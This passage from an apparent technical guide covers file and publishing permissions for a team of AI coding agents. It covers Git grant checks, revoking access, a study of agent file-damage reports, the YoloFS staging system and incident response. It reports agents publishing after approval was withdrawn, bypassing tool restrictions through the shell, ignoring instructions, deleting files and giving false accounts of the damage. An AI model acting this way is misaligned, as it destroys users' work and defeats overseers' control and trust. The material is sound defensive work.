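Three of the nine got through because the permission disappeared after the second check. The other six involved evidence that the second check didn't fully examine. The perfect score in the last row shows only that the service enforces rules it already has. If the owner leaves a condition out of a rule, the service won't check it.

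In another experiment, which resembles the gatekeeper's work, agents fixed bugs and published the result to a Git repository, but the owner withdrew approval without telling the agent after it had read the approval. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, all 12 unauthorized publications went through when the service checked only the state of the repository. The code passed its tests each time, so testing did not reveal the problem. When the service also checked the approval at the moment of publication, none went through. In 11 of 12 cases the agents then published to a separately approved staging area, as their instructions allowed.

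Telling agents that a permission has been withdrawn also helps. In a study of 36 cases per model, Sonnet 5.5 completed 30 unauthorized changes without a notice and none with one, but a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, still completed 15 with notices. A notice can also arrive too late, so the service has to make the final permission check.

Git can perform this check because it can test several references and update them in one transaction. The owner could create a reference called refs/grants/b2 for as long as B2 may publish. In the last step of publishing, the gatekeeper would give `git update-ref --stdin` these instructions:

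```
start
verify refs/grants/b2 <approved-value>
update refs/heads/main <new-commit> <old-commit>
prepare
commit
```

If the owner has deleted the grant or the main branch has moved, Git changes nothing. This command doesn't run the update hook, so the gatekeeper must check that the new commit descends from the old one.

### Revoking access when a lineage ends

Suppose the owner ends lineage C. Removing its agents from the lin-c group doesn't affect processes that are already running, so a safe order is:

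1. Delete the lineage's publishing grants, so that submissions already in the queue fail.
2. Stop every process under the accounts of C1 to C4, including scheduled jobs that could start new ones.
3. Lock the accounts, remove them from their groups, and cancel their SSH keys and access tokens.
4. Make /lineage/C read-only and give its files to an account that no agent controls.
5. Run the permission tests again. The lineage has 148 file and publishing tests, of which 32 used to succeed. All 148 should now fail.

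The owner should keep the locked accounts. Linux may give a deleted account's numerical ID to a new account, which would then own any files that still carry that ID.

Some permissions also last for a fixed time after the service issues them. When approvals and files are on different servers, Santos-Grueiro's design uses a single-use permit that remains valid until it expires, even if the owner withdraws the approval. C1 could therefore publish after its lineage has ended, up to a second later with a one-second permit or up to an hour later with a one-hour permit.

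### How agents damage files

Permissions can't prevent every bad write, because an agent must be able to change its own files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

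They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

| Question, for the incidents and attacks | Findings |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or corrupted files (44%), deleted them (39%), leaked secrets (17%) |
| Where was the harm? | Partly or wholly outside the project in 42% |
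| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened (68%), admitted the harm (21%), gave a false account (11%) |
| Could the user recover? | Easily (31%), with substantial effort (29%), partly or not at all (40%) |

The last two rows leave out reports that lacked this information. People are more likely to post about a wiped disk than about a file they restored in a minute, so the 40% is probably too high for ordinary accidents. We can't tell from the reports how often agents damage files, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

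The causes are more useful to a designer. In 77 of the 290 reports, an agent could use the shell to get around a restriction on its built-in tools. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 38, the agent had ignored an explicit instruction, and in 28, an instruction had dropped out of the agent's context during a long session.

### Snapshots and staged changes

Git can restore only what someone has committed. It misses ignored files and files outside the repository, and an agent with write access can delete the history. A snapshot of the whole disk covers more, but restoring one to undo agent B2's mistake also removes agent A3's later work.

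Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that handles recovery for each agent session. It sits between the agent and the ordinary files and has three main features:

- It stages every change, so the real files stay as they were until the user accepts the result. The agent can't accept its own changes.
- It takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, and the record keeps the states that it abandoned.
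- It asks the user when the agent tries to use a sensitive path that no rule covers yet. The user can turn the answer into a rule or change it later, and a new rule applies from the next access.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. One such command was a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code asked the user for confirmation in one task and let the damage happen in the other ten. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, for example when a deployment script deleted the source files after copying them. YoloFS still held those changes back, so the user could have rejected them.

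Claude Code succeeded on 99% of 112 routine tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced user interruptions from an average of 0.9 per task to 0.4. It added almost no time to reading and writing files. An ordinary overlay failed after about 50 snapshots, whereas YoloFS handled hundreds.

The projects in the 11 damage tasks had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to notice. A build that changes thousands of files would be harder for the agent and the user to judge. YoloFS also can't undo a leak, and it leaves conflicts between agents to other programs, so the twelve agents would still need the gatekeeper.

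The owner can get some of the same protection with ordinary tools by taking frequent, separate snapshots of each lineage's directory. Restoring /lineage/B then leaves A and C unchanged. The owner should keep the snapshots on storage that no agent's account can change, and practise restoring from them before an emergency.

### What to do after a bad write

Suppose B2 runs a cleanup script at 14:00 that replaces several of lineage B's source files with placeholders. At 14:20, B3 copies one of the placeholders, and at 14:40 it publishes a change that includes the copy. The owner notices at 15:00.

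1. **Stop.** The owner suspends all four agents in lineage B, since they share the directory, and pauses publishing for everyone. Suspending a process is better than ending it, because a running program may still hold a deleted file open, and root can then recover the contents. If the script exposed a token, the owner replaces it immediately.
2. **Preserve the record.** Before repairing anything, the owner copies the damaged directory, its permissions, the session logs and the gatekeeper's ledger to a place that no agent can write to. B2's own explanation can help, but the owner should check it against the logs, since some agents in Zhong and colleagues' reports gave false accounts.
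3. **Restore.** The owner restores the 13:55 snapshot to a new directory and compares it with the damaged one, which may also contain good work from after 14:00. In /shared, a new commit that reverses B3's change is safer than moving the branch back, because other agents may have built on later commits.
4. **Trace what depended on it.** The logs show who read the damaged files between 14:00 and 15:00, and the "derived from" fields and content hashes lead to copies, as in the recall of the faulty helper. The gatekeeper tests every affected component again.
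5. **Correct the rule.** If the script could write to more files than it needed, the owner narrows its permissions and adds a test that would have caught the problem. Telling B2 to be more careful is not enough, because agents can ignore or lose instructions. The owner then runs the full set of permission tests before restarting lineage B and reopening publishing.
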